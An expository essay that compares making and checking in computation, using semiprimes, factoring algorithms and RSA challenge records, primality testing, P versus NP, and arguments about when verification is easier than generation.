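# Making versus checking in computation: semiprimes, factoring and the halting problem

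## What is being compared when making is set against checking?

The common claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one has a formal version in the theory of computation and a practical version wherever someone hands work to another person or a machine and wants to know whether the result is any good. People often raise two counterexamples. The first concerns semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes (which may be equal). Anyone can produce one by multiplying two primes, but nobody knows a fast method for determining whether an arbitrary long number is a semiprime. The second concerns programs that halt, meaning that they finish instead of running for ever. It is easy to write a program that prints a single word and stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

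The two sides are usually called "generation" and "verification", and each word covers more than one activity. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, offers factoring as a case where verification is far easier. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Here generating means finding the factors of a given number, and verifying means testing proposed factors. The same arithmetic also provides a counterexample to the claim that verification is easier than generation. In the counterexample, generating means making up any semiprime, and verifying means deciding whether a given number is a semiprime without being told its factors.

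### Four tasks

An instance is one particular input to a problem, such as one number or one program. A witness is evidence that makes a true claim quick to check.

| Task | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make | A required property | Any one object that has the property; the maker chooses which |
| Solve | An instance that somebody else has set | An answer to that instance |
| Recognise | An object, with nothing else to go on | Yes or no: does it have the property? |
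| Check | An object, a claim about it and a witness | The claim accepted or rejected |

Someone who wants to make a semiprime can pick two primes, such as 7 and 13, and multiply them to get 91. The maker is free to choose any primes, so 2 × 3 = 6 would also work and takes less effort.

Solving means finding the prime factors of 91. Dividing by 2, 3 and 5 leaves remainders, and then 7 goes in exactly 13 times. Recognising means deciding only whether 91 is a semiprime. The obvious method is the same search, followed by a check that both factors are prime. A recogniser must also reject numbers that are not semiprimes, such as 97, which is prime, and 105, which is 3 × 5 × 7.

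Checking starts from 91 and the witness, 7 and 13, and takes one multiplication and two primality tests. Those tests stay manageable for long numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena showed in 2004 that a feasible algorithm can tell primes from other numbers. The algorithm doesn't have to factor the numbers it rejects.

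Someone who makes 91 by multiplying 7 and 13 already has the witness, which is that pair of factors. *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (Abadi, Allender and colleagues, 1990) studies the difference between producing an instance together with its witness and finding a witness for a given instance. It describes a setting, common in cryptography, where two parties have equal computing power but one knows an answer the other cannot find, perhaps because it constructed the problem and answer together.

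Solving and recognising look more alike, and sometimes a method for one yields a method for the other. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions of the form "does 91 have a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than *y*?" The answer is yes when *y* is 45, 22 or 11, no for 5, yes for 8 and 7, and no for 6. These seven questions locate the factor 7, and in general the number of questions grows only with the number of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this question as the yes-or-no version of factoring because a fast way to answer it would give a fast way to factor. By contrast, a yes to "Is 91 a semiprime?" reveals neither 7 nor 13 and offers no obvious way to narrow the search.

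The tasks are also separate in Sudoku, a puzzle most people know from solving it. The solver receives a partly filled grid and must complete it so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9.

Making a solvable grid is much less work. The top three rows can be 123456789, 456789123 and 789123456. Moving the first digit of each row to the end gives the next three rows (234567891, 567891234, 891234567), and doing the same to those gives the last three. The result obeys all the rules, so erasing any of its cells leaves a grid that has a solution. Checking a completed grid means going through 27 groups of nine cells and confirming that the original clues are still in place. The completed grid is the witness that the puzzle has a solution.

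The recogniser is given only the partly filled grid and must say whether any solution exists. A reliable recogniser could also be used to solve the grid. The solver puts a 1 in the first empty cell and asks whether the grid still has a solution, tries 2 if it doesn't, and so on. This never takes more than nine questions per empty cell. If a grid has no solution, there is no completed grid to offer as proof. Cook observes that showing a problem has no solution is typically harder than showing that it has one, because it is difficult to know when one has looked hard enough, although for some problems a certificate can settle the matter.

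The comparison depends on the required property as much as on whether the task is making or checking. A newspaper wants a grid with exactly one solution, and the rubbing-out recipe does not guarantee that. In *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, Yato and Seta (2003) examined the problem of finding a second solution when one is already given, and connected it with the difficulty of designing puzzles. Their results cover Number Place, another name for Sudoku, and imply that it is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Such results concern grids of every size. The ordinary nine-by-nine grid has finitely many starting positions, so a large enough list could hold all the answers.

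Discussions of AI also use this pair of words loosely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists Sudoku among the tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve, and says that confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Both examples compare solving a given instance with checking a proposed answer. Wei then turns to tasks that take longer to verify than to propose. Stating a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Wei now compares making a suggestion with recognising a good one, since the proposer could name any diet and the tester has only the proposal to work from. The making is also incomplete, because nobody yet knows whether the diet benefits people.

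### Measuring the work

To compare the difficulty of two tasks, we need a measure of effort. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they require, counts the basic steps an algorithm takes and studies how that count grows with the length of the input. The length of a number is how many digits it has, which is far smaller than the number itself when the number is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that 60 binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the estimated age of the universe in seconds.

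Euclid's algorithm and trial division, both old methods, show the effect. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides both of two given numbers. It divides the larger by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and continues until the remainder is 0. Starting from 91 and 35, the remainders are 21, 14, 7 and 0, so the answer is 7. The algorithm needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Trial division looks for a factor of a single number by trying one possible divisor after another. It can stop at the number's square root, because any factor above the square root has a partner below it.

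The table below gives upper bounds for a number of *d* decimal digits and includes *d*³ as an example of a fixed power. The last column assumes a machine that tries a billion divisors a second.

| Digits (*d*) | Euclid's algorithm, divisions | *d*³ | Trial division, divisors tried | Time for trial division |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
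| 20 | 100 | 8,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| 30 | 150 | 27,000 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 40 | 200 | 64,000 | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |
| 100 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10³³ years |

Doubling the number of digits doubles the bound for Euclid's algorithm, multiplies *d*³ by eight, and squares the bound for trial division. A person can write down a 100-digit number in a couple of minutes, but no machine will ever finish trying the possible divisors up to its square root. Trial division looks fast only when its steps are compared with the number itself, which is far larger than its square root, rather than with the number of digits.

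An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of the input's length bounds its running time. This is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible", though an algorithm that needed *d*¹⁰⁰ steps for a *d*-digit input would qualify and be useless. Euclid's algorithm runs in polynomial time and trial division does not, but that leaves open whether some other method of factoring is fast. Better methods exist, and Cook (2018), in *RSA numbers and factoring*, notes that nobody has proved that factoring has to be as difficult as it appears.

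### Hard on which inputs?

In this theory, hardness is a property of problems, not of single instances. A program that only prints "yes" correctly recognises 91 as a semiprime, but the difficulty arises when one algorithm has to give the right answer for every number.

The standard measure is an algorithm's running time on the slowest instance of each input length. A problem is hard in the worst case if every feasible algorithm fails on some instances, even if most instances are easy. An even number is a semiprime exactly when half of it is prime, which is quick to test. Half of all whole numbers are even, so recognising semiprimes is easy for at least half of all numbers, however hard it is for the rest.

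Average-case hardness is a stronger condition. It requires every feasible algorithm to fail on a substantial share of instances drawn at random from a stated distribution, which specifies how likely each instance is. A problem that is hard under one distribution may not be hard under another, so cryptographers multiply large random primes instead of picking whole numbers at random. Abadi and colleagues record a widely held but unproved assumption that, for instances an efficient program can generate, any polynomial-time factoring algorithm fails on any chosen constant fraction once the numbers are long enough.

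Satisfiability, or SAT, shows how much the two measures can differ. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Cook and Mitchell (1997) describe it as apparently intractable in the worst case, although many instances are easy in practice.

Abadi and colleagues give a recipe for making solved instances of a famously hard problem. The instances are easy, although the recipe looks as if it should produce difficult ones. The maker chooses a secret setting of the variables, then writes many short conditions, each on three randomly chosen variables. A condition specifies a value for each of its three variables and is met if at least one of them has that value. Three variables allow eight such conditions, of which the secret setting satisfies seven, and the maker picks one of the seven at random. Across those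 seven, each variable appears with its secret value four times and with the opposite value three times. Given enough conditions, a solver can therefore find the secret setting by counting which value appears more often for each variable.

The halting problem is undecidable. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. Such problems were discovered in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts that David Hilbert had believed every mathematical problem was solvable, and that Gödel, Turing and Church showed otherwise. Like worst-case hardness, undecidability concerns whether a single algorithm can handle every instance, but for undecidability the running time doesn't matter.

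A checker may have a more modest job. A sound checker never accepts a false claim, though it may reject true ones. Imagine a program that accepts a number as a semiprime only after finding a prime factor below 100 and confirming that the other factor is prime. It accepts 91. It turns away 10,403, which is 101 × 103 and a perfectly good semiprime, but it never lets an impostor through. (A program that rejects everything is sound too, so soundness alone is not much of a recommendation.)

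Suppose a careless checker takes a number with two proposed factors and multiplies them, but does not test whether they are prime. It correctly accepts 91 with 7 and 13, but an adversary can fool it by submitting 105 with 7 and 15, since 15 is not prime. An adversary here is anyone who chooses an input to make the checker fail. Abadi and colleagues instead use the word for the party trying to solve an instance that a generator has produced, and both uses are common in cryptography. An adversary who picks the input has no reason to pick a typical one, so a checker's good record on random instances may be little protection against one.

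"Checking is easier than producing" could therefore compare checking with solving, recognising with making, or some other pair of the four tasks. It could refer to the worst instance, a random one, or one an opponent chose. Cook's factoring example and the semiprime counterexample are both correct about the tasks they compare. The remaining question is which pairs of tasks one can fairly compare, and on which inputs.

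## Why is a semiprime easy to make and hard to recognise?

In RSA, an encryption system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman invented in 1977, each user has a public number that is a semiprime, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who found the primes could work out the user's private key. Current practice is to use public numbers of at least 2,048 binary digits, or bits, which is about 617 decimal digits. An ordinary laptop can usually make one in under a second.

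### Making a 2,048-bit semiprime

The maker needs two primes of 1,024 bits each, and finds them by guessing and testing:

1. Draw a random odd number of 1,024 bits.
2. Test whether it is prime, and draw again if it isn't.
3. After finding two primes, multiply them.

Finding the primes is quick because they are fairly common, even among long numbers. By the prime number theorem, about one number in ln *x* is prime near a large number *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,024-bit numbers, ln *x* is about 710. Skipping even numbers halves that, so about 1 odd candidate in 355 is prime, and the maker can expect to try about 710 candidates to find two primes. Dividing by the 24 odd primes below 100 quickly eliminates about three quarters of them.

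The usual primality test for the survivors is the Miller-Rabin test, which relies on two facts about a prime *n*. If *n* does not divide *a*, then *a* raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*. And a square leaves remainder 1 only if the number being squared leaves remainder 1 or *n* − 1. The tester halves *n* − 1 until the result is an odd number *m*, raises a randomly chosen base *a* to the power *m*, and then squares the result repeatedly, which doubles the power each time until it returns to *n* − 1. If *n* is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or the remainder *n* − 1 appears before the power reaches *n* − 1. A number that meets neither condition is certainly composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself.

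Testing 91 with base 2 requires computing only one power, because halving 90 once gives the odd number 45. Dividing 2⁴⁵ by 91 leaves remainder 57, which is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 is composite. This test doesn't require finding the factors 7 and 13. Even for a 1,024-bit exponent, repeated squaring needs only about a thousand squarings.

An odd composite number can pass the test, but with at most a quarter of the possible bases. After 40 random bases, the chance that a given composite has passed every time is below 1 in 10²⁴. The bases have to be random, because an opponent who knows them in advance can prepare a composite that passes. The algorithm of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena has no chance of error and always finishes in polynomial time. It is mainly of theoretical interest, because other methods prove primality faster in practice, as *Deterministic Factoring with Oracles* (Morain, Renault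 and Smith, 2018) points out.

At no point has the maker factored anything or asked whether a given number is a semiprime.

### Recognising one without its factors

Suppose someone has to decide whether 2,021,027 is a semiprime. If they try dividing it by each prime in order, the first 168 fail. The 169th prime, 1009, divides it exactly and gives 2003, which is also prime, so 2,021,027 is a semiprime. In the worst case, the search would have continued through all 223 primes up to the number's square root, about 1,422.

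Someone who only needs to know whether a number is a semiprime can do less work. A number with three or more prime factors must have one no larger than its cube root, since three larger factors would multiply to more than the number. The cube root of 2,021,027 is a little over 126, and there are 30 primes below that. A primality test shows that 2,021,027 is composite, and 30 divisions show that none of those primes divides it. It therefore has exactly two prime factors, and we know this without finding either.

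The method also works for numbers that have a small factor. The cube root of 1,001 is just over 10, and dividing 1,001 by 7 gives 143. Because 143 is not prime, 1,001 has at least three prime factors and is not a semiprime.

Recognising 2,021,027 as a semiprime therefore takes 30 divisions and a primality test, while factoring it takes 169 divisions. But the cube-root test becomes impractical for larger numbers. The cube root of a *d*-digit number is roughly 10 to the power *d*/3, so every three extra digits multiply the work by ten. At a billion divisors a second, the test would take 10 seconds for a 30-digit number and 3,200 years for a 60-digit one. At 617 digits there are more than 10²⁰⁵ possible divisors, and trying only primes barely helps.

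For long numbers, it is also quicker to find the factors by a better method than to use the cube-root test to show that there are two of them. Pollard's rho, a method from 1975, takes about *n*^(1/4) steps to find a factor of *n*, according to the historical table in *Integer Factoring Algorithms*, although that figure rests on a heuristic argument. *On Factoring and Power Divisor Problems via Rank-3 Lattices and the Second Vector* (Gao and Feng, 2025) cites a proof by Harvey that an algorithm making no random choices can factor any number completely in about *n*^(1/5) steps. For a 60-digit number, that is roughly 10¹² steps, ignoring smaller terms, compared with 10²⁰ for the cube-root test.

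### Is recognising as hard as factoring?

Factoring a number shows whether it is a semiprime. No known general test for semiprimes is faster than factoring, but nobody has proved that the two tasks are equally hard. They may not be, because primality tests can distinguish numbers with one prime factor from numbers with several without finding any of the factors. No known method distinguishes numbers with two prime factors from numbers with three in this way.

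One approach is to ask which facts about a number would reveal its factors. Researchers imagine an oracle, a device that instantly answers one type of question, and then work out what else would become easy. Morain and colleagues study several oracles for factoring. One returns the Euler totient of *n*, written φ(*n*), which counts how many of the numbers from 1 to *n* − 1 share no factor with *n* other than 1.

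For a product *n* of two different primes *p* and *q*, the totient is (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which equals *n* + 1 − (*p* + *q*). When *n* is 2,021,027, the totient is 2,018,016. Subtracting it from *n* + 1 gives 3,012, the sum of the two primes. The square of their difference is 3,012² − 4 × 2,021,027 = 988,036, so the difference is 994. The primes are therefore 2003 and 1009.

When *n* has more than two prime factors, knowing its totient still lets us factor it efficiently with a method that makes random choices. Doing so without random choices is harder, but Morain and colleagues prove that it is possible under certain conditions, for example when *n* has at least three prime factors, all different, and the largest exceeds the square root of *n*. They also recount a result of Bach, Miller and Shallit that an oracle for the sum of a number's divisors would make factoring efficient. The reason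 is easy to see for a semiprime. The divisors of 91 are 1, 7, 13 and 91, which add up to 112, and subtracting 1 and 91 leaves 20, the sum of the two primes.

Knowing only the number of divisors is much less useful for factoring. A product of two different primes has four divisors, and the only other numbers with four are cubes of primes, which are easy to spot. An oracle for the number of divisors would therefore recognise semiprimes, but its answer is four for every product of two different primes, whatever their size. A semiprime test gives no more information than this oracle. By comparison, Morain and colleagues describe a method of Coppersmith's that factors an RSA number in polynomial time given half the bits of one prime, or 512 bits for a 2,048-bit number.

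Terence Tao has given a heuristic argument that counting prime factors is about as hard as finding them. The argument, reposted as *How hard is it to compute the number of prime factors* (2010), starts from the expectation that a method for factoring-type problems on whole numbers will also work in larger number systems, such as the Gaussian integers. These are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. An ordinary prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a product of two Gaussian primes, as in 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), while a prime that leaves remainder 3 remains prime.

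The numbers 65 = 5 × 13 and 77 = 7 × 11 each have two prime factors in the ordinary integers. In the Gaussian integers, 65 has four, because 5 and 13 both split, while 77 still has two. A fast method for counting prime factors that worked in both systems would therefore reveal what remainders the hidden primes leave on division by 4. Other number systems would reveal other remainders. Tao expects that a fairly small number of systems, bounded by a power of the number of digits, would supply enough remainders to determine the primes completely. The same reasoning applies to a semiprime test, because testing for exactly two prime factors is enough to distinguish 65 from 77 in the Gaussian integers. It doesn't apply to a primality test, because both numbers are composite in both systems.

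Tao's argument depends on the method carrying over, so it would not turn a semiprime test that exploited a peculiarity of the ordinary whole numbers into a factoring method. He also notes an exception that concerns parity, whether a count is odd or even. Participants in Polymath4, an open online collaboration on finding primes, found a relatively quick way to compute the parity of the number of primes up to a limit. *Draft version of polymath4 paper* (Tao, 2010) describes a version for short intervals near *x* that takes somewhat fewer than √*x* steps. Attempts to extract other useful information by varying the computation had failed. The parity of a number's count of prime factors would not be enough on its own to recognise a semiprime, because a number with four prime factors also has an even count.

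It is therefore plausible that recognising semiprimes is about as hard as factoring them, though nobody has proved or disproved this. The computation needed to factor semiprimes is then the best available guide to the computation needed to recognise them.

### What factoring costs

For long numbers, the fastest known general method on ordinary computers is the general number field sieve, which dates from 1993. It builds on a method that works by hand for small numbers, which is to find two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder on division by *n*. For example, 10² and 3² both leave remainder 9 on division by 91. Hence 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), and this gives the factors 7 and 13. For a long number, such a pair is too hard to find by trial and error, so the sieve collects an enormous number of partial relations and uses linear algebra to find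 a combination that produces two squares.

Its running time is roughly

exp( (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3) ),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x* and the constant (64/9)^(1/3) is about 1.923. The exact expression has a correction to the constant that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. This lies between polynomial and exponential time. Going from 1,024 bits to 2,048 multiplies the estimate by about a billion, where *d*³ would grow only eightfold.

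Researchers measure progress in factoring on the RSA numbers, a list of semiprimes published in 1991 as a public challenge. In February 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit product of two 125-digit primes. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the team used tens of thousands of machines over a few months to do work that would have taken a single processor core 2,700 years.

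That record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. He used the same algorithm but moved the most demanding parts to graphics processors (GPUs). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the work took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth around $414,000, over roughly two weeks. Sieving took most of that and yielded 13.85 billion relations. The linear algebra then involved a matrix of 656 million rows. Checking the result is easier because, as Scientific American explains, anyone can divide RSA-260 by the 130-digit factor that Lu supplied.

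Lu held the record for 16 days. On 19 September Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, using about 30 GPU-years of computing over 10 days. In November Lu factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter. RSA-896 is therefore the largest RSA number factored to date, and its 896 bits are fewer than half the length of a standard 2,048-bit key. If we ignore the correction, the formula suggests that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. This estimate could be far off, but it would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for the computation to be practical.

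### How firm is the evidence that factoring is hard?

The running time of the number field sieve is partly conjecture, because its analysis assumes that useful relations turn up as often as they would among random numbers. The standard proved bound comes from *A Rigorous Time Bound for Factoring Integers* (Lenstra and Pomerance, 1992), which shows that an algorithm using random choices can factor any number *n* in an expected time of about exp(√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*)). This bound grows faster than the sieve's estimated time.

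Google claimed in November 2026 to have improved on that bound. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a system of AI agents, produced a proof of a bound with the same powers of ln *n* and ln ln *n* as the number field sieve, but with a constant of 105 instead of 1.923. At the time, the proof still needed examination and Google had not yet published the files for checking it by computer. Even if the proof is right, the constant is so large that the new bound is lower than the 1992 one only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits, which makes it irrelevant to encryption.

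Bounds like these are upper limits on the time factoring needs. There is still no proof that it needs more than polynomial time on a classical computer, meaning one that does not exploit quantum effects. Factoring is thought to be hard because many capable people, with a large incentive to find a fast method, have looked for one and have not published any. That is decent evidence, but it would not reveal a secret discovery. Rumours of such a discovery at an AI company spread in late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) found that the Anthropic paper at the centre of the excitement did not concern RSA.

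The conjecture also applies only to classical computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers, so factoring and recognising semiprimes would both be feasible on such a machine.

Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern in the remainders of powers. Divided by 91, the successive powers of 3 leave remainders 3, 9, 27, 81, 61 and 1, and then the same six values repeat. The length of the cycle, here 6, is called the order of 3. Since 3⁶ = (3³)² = 27² leaves remainder 1, 91 divides 27² − 1 = 26 × 28. Euclid's algorithm then finds that 91 shares the factor 13 with 26 and the factor 7 with 28. Some starting numbers have an odd order or give only the trivial factors 1 and *n*, and the algorithm must then try another. For a product of two odd primes, a random starting number with an even order works at least half the time.

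All of this is easy on a classical computer except finding the order, since the cycle for a 617-digit number can be far too long to list. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, a combined state in which each component contains the result for a different power. Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) explains that reading this state directly would be useless because it yields only one random component. Shor found a way to process the superposition first so that reading it gives information about the cycle's length. In 2023 Oded Regev published a variant that, for long *b*-bit numbers, needs about *b*^1.5 quantum operations per run, compared with about *b*² for Shor's algorithm. Martin Ekerå, a cryptographer, told Quanta Magazine that it would take further work to beat the best versions of Shor's algorithm in practice.

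The obstacle is hardware, because quantum bits, or qubits, make errors, and correcting them takes many extra qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million imperfect qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. Most of the reduction came from theoretical improvements in algorithms and error correction, and no machine of that size existed at the time.

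### Random numbers that come with their factors

The recipe at the start of this section produces only numbers with two prime factors of equal length. The maker may instead want to pick any number up to some limit *N* with equal probability, and also know its prime factors. Picking the number first would mean factoring it. Multiplying random primes supplies the factors, but makes some products more likely than others.

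Eric Bach solved this problem in 1988. His method picks one prime power with carefully weighted probabilities, generates the rest of the number in the same way from a smaller range, and throws away some results at random to even out the chances. In 2003 Adam Kalai published a slower method that is simple enough to carry out by hand:

1. Draw a random number from 1 to *N*. Draw the next from 1 to the number just drawn, and continue until the draw is 1.
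2. Multiply together all the primes in the list, counting repeats, to get *r*. (If there are none, *r* is 1.)
3. If *r* is larger than *N*, start again.
4. Otherwise keep *r* with probability *r*/*N*, and start again if it is not kept.

Let *N* be 100, and suppose the first list is 63, 13, 8, 7, 2, 1. The primes are 13, 7 and 2, and their product is 182, which is too large. The second list is 88, 13, 10, 7, 4, 1. Its primes are 13 and 7, so *r* is 91, and the maker keeps it with a probability of 91 per cent. If the maker keeps 91, they already know its factors, because they tested the numbers in the list for primality and did not need to factor anything.

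To show that every number up to *N* is equally likely, we first work out how often a prime such as 13 appears in a list. The first entry that is 13 or less is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 13, so it is 13 with probability 1/13. If it is 13, the next draw has the same chance of being 13 again. In general, a prime *p* appears exactly *k* times with probability (1/*p*)^*k* × (1 − 1/*p*), independently of the other primes. Multiplying these probabilities over all primes up to *N* gives the probability that the product is *r*. This equals *C*/*r*, where *C* is the product of all the terms (1 − 1/*p*) and is the same for every *r*. Smaller numbers are therefore more likely, but step 4 corrects for this exactly, so each number from 1 to *N* has probability *C*/*N* per attempt.

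For *N* = 100, *C* is about 0.12, so the maker needs about eight attempts on average. For 1,024-bit numbers, the maker needs about 1,260 lists of about 710 entries each, or around 900,000 primality tests. That is far more than generating two random primes requires, but it is still feasible because the number of tests grows only with the square of the number of digits. In Bach's method, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of digits.

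Repeating either method until the result has exactly two prime factors gives a random semiprime, with every semiprime up to *N* equally likely. About one in 190 numbers near 2,048 bits is a semiprime. Nearly 40 per cent of these semiprimes would be useless for encryption because they have a prime factor below a million. Trial division finds that factor almost immediately, and a primality test on the remaining factor then confirms that the number is a semiprime. The equal-length recipe avoids such small factors because it multiplies two 1,024-bit primes.

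## When is checking no harder than solving?

A long semiprime seems hard to recognise, but it is easy to check once someone supplies its two prime factors. In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check given suitable evidence. People often cite the "P versus NP" problem as the reason for thinking that checking is easier than solving.

### What P versus NP asks

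P and NP are classes of yes/no problems, also called decision problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats each one as a set, so that deciding whether a number is prime means deciding whether it belongs to the set of primes. A problem is in P if some polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. A problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker that takes an instance and a proposed witness, and meets two conditions:

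- When the answer is yes, at least one witness makes the checker accept, and the length of that witness is at most a fixed power of the length of the instance.
- When the answer is no, the checker rejects every proposed witness.

The witness for "Is 91 a semiprime?" is the pair 7 and 13. The checker rejects every pair for 105, because no two primes multiply to it. The definition requires only that a witness exists for each "yes", however hard it is to find.

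Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself can ignore the witness. P versus NP asks whether every problem in NP is also in P. Some problems known to be in NP have later been shown to be in P. Researchers have known since the mid-1970s that primality testing is in NP, but it wasn't shown to be in P until 2002, when Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found an algorithm that proved it (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021).

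If P equals NP, finding witnesses is easy too. A solver could build a witness digit by digit by asking yes/no questions, as in the Sudoku example. Each question is in NP, so each would have a fast answer. Factoring would then be feasible on an ordinary computer.

The P versus NP question concerns only the worst case on classical computers. Aaronson's *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* lists several related questions that would remain open even if P and NP differ, such as whether the hardest problems in NP are easy on average or easy for a quantum computer.

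Most specialists think that P and NP differ. Lipton and Regan (2020), in *our thoughts on pnp*, cite polls by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch in which 80 per cent held this view, with higher support among people who had worked more on the problem. A proof would have to rule out every possible polynomial-time algorithm for some problem in NP. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* argues that nobody has a viable approach.

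A claim from October 2026 may have slightly weakened the consensus that P and NP differ. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* describes an algorithm that an AI system found for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three variables. If correct, the algorithm would be much faster than experts had thought possible, though still slow on large formulas. Twyman is not a specialist and relies on an AI model's explanation, and experts had not finished reviewing the result. It would not settle P versus NP, but Ryan Williams of MIT reportedly said that computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that the two are equal.

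Whether or not P equals NP, easy checking is part of the definition of NP. The class contains the problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it is not evidence that answers to problems in general are easy to check. John Wentworth makes this point in the forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, concluding that checking is easier among problems for which checking is easy. Even that needs a qualification, since solving problems in P is feasible as well. One commenter replied that most people's intuitions about checking come from everyday experience instead, such as finding it easier to review a paper than to write one. If so, P versus NP doesn't help defend those intuitions.

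### Running the solver again

There is a more general argument, which applies outside NP as well. Another commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that checking never has to be harder than solving, provided we are free to choose what counts as a proof:

1. Take any yes/no problem and an algorithm that solves it, by finding a proof whenever one exists and reporting failure otherwise.
2. Replace the old proofs with an empty one, containing nothing at all.
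3. To check the empty proof for a given instance, run the solver on that instance and accept if it finds an old proof.

The new checker accepts exactly the right instances and takes about as long as the solver. When the solver runs in polynomial time, so does the checker, which is why every problem in P is also in NP.

Checking can be easier when the checker is free to choose the form of proof. Suppose, absurdly, that a proof that a number is even must consist of half the number and a new 2,048-bit semiprime. Such a proof is easy to produce but hard to check in full, because the checker must recognise a semiprime without its factors. A checker who can change the rules can ignore the semiprime and look at the number's last digit.

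The argument also requires the solver and the checker to face the same instance. The checker must be able to run the solver's method, which it can't do if the solver is a secret program or a person who had a flash of insight. It must have good reason to trust that method, since running a faulty algorithm twice repeats its mistakes. The checker also needs as much computing power as the solver used, so checking the factors of RSA-260 this way would mean repeating the whole computation.

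Under those conditions, checking is no harder than solving, but it may not be any easier. The commenter noted that the argument does not establish the interesting claim, which is that P and NP differ: some problems are easy to check with the right kind of proof but hard to solve by any method.

### When the maker picks the instance

Someone who multiplies two secret primes knows that the product is a semiprime without having solved anything, so the checker has no solver to run. Repeating the maker's procedure would almost certainly produce a different semiprime, since there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of 1,024 bits to choose from. The checker could reproduce the same number only by making the same random choices as the maker, and anyone who knows those choices knows the factors.

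There is still a limit to how much harder it can be to recognise an object than to make it. Suppose a recipe runs in polynomial time and makes some random choices. A record of those choices is a short witness that the recipe can produce a particular object, because a checker can follow the recipe with the same choices and compare the results. The question "Could this recipe have produced this object?" is therefore always in NP, as one of Wentworth's commenters observed. If P equals NP, the question can always be answered quickly, and multiplying secret primes no longer produces numbers that are hard to recognise. If a recipe makes no random choices, the checker can run it and compare the results.

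The maker also loses the advantage if the task is to list every object with the property. The semiprimes below 30 are 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15, 21, 22, 25 and 26. A checker given a list that omits 21 or includes 27 can find the error by making the correct list and comparing the two. As another commenter pointed out, producing a complete list therefore cannot be easier than checking one, provided it is easy to tell whether two entries are the same. The argument works because only one list is correct, apart from the order of its entries, so the maker cannot choose only convenient cases.

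Checking such a list is still infeasible. A list of all the 2,048-bit semiprimes would have nearly 10⁶¹⁴ entries, too many for anyone to write down.

### When many answers are correct

Rerunning a solver to check an answer is less useful when a question has several correct answers. A solver asked for a divisor of 1,001 other than 1 and 1,001 might return 7. If the answer being checked is 143, the checker can't tell from the mismatch whether it is correct. Both answers are correct, since 7 × 143 = 1,001.

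An appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) discusses how the number of correct answers affects how hard it is to verify an answer compared with generating one. If a question has a unique answer, one call to a solver is enough to check any proposed answer. But someone who has only a checker may have to try an enormous number of candidates before finding the one it accepts.

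Trial and error becomes more practical as the share of correct answers grows. If *A* of *S* possible answers are correct, a maker who draws candidates at random and checks each one needs *S*/*A* attempts on average. A 40-digit code with one correct value would take 10⁴⁰ attempts, but primes are common enough that a maker following the recipe for semiprimes can find them by guessing.

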